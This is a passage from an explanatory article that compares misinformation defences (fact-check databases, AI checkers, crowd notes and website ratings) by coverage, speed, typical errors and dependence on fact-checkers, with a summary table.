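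It would also miss most of the harm that the Facebook vaccine study found, because that harm came largely from misleading headlines on mainstream sites. Ratings don't help with posts that have no link, including WhatsApp messages, screenshots and the photos that Caulfield's agent examined. A publisher can also avoid a bad rating by moving to a new web address.

Ratings are better used as weak evidence about where to look first. The defence that Eletter and colleagues tested gives statements from better-rated sites a small advantage but gives more weight to agreement between sources, so one respected site can't outweigh all the others. A platform could use low ratings to decide which stories to send to fact-checkers or an AI checker, without treating the rating as a verdict.

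### Comparing the options

The speeds in the table are rough. The speed for AI checkers assumes that Caulfield's agent took about eight hours to check 82 photos, or around six minutes each.

| Option | What it can cover | Speed | Typical errors | Dependence on fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database filter | Claims with an entry in the database | Seconds, but often days before the entry exists | Wrong matches, outdated verdicts | Complete |
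| AI checker | Claims with evidence online | Minutes | Wrong verdicts on new events, trust in bad sources | Partial, and greatest for old hoaxes |
| Crowd notes | Public posts that contributors choose and agree about | Hours to days | No note on divisive claims, misleading notes that a majority likes | Partial, and greatest for conspiracy theories |
| Website ratings | Links to rated sites | Immediate | Accurate stories from bad sites blocked, false ones from good sites missed | Low, though fact-checkers produce some ratings |

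Of the three, AI checkers do the most to fill the coverage gap. For example, one could investigate a small-town rumour about parking charges by reading the council's website. But if the council hasn't published its charges, somebody still has to phone and ask.
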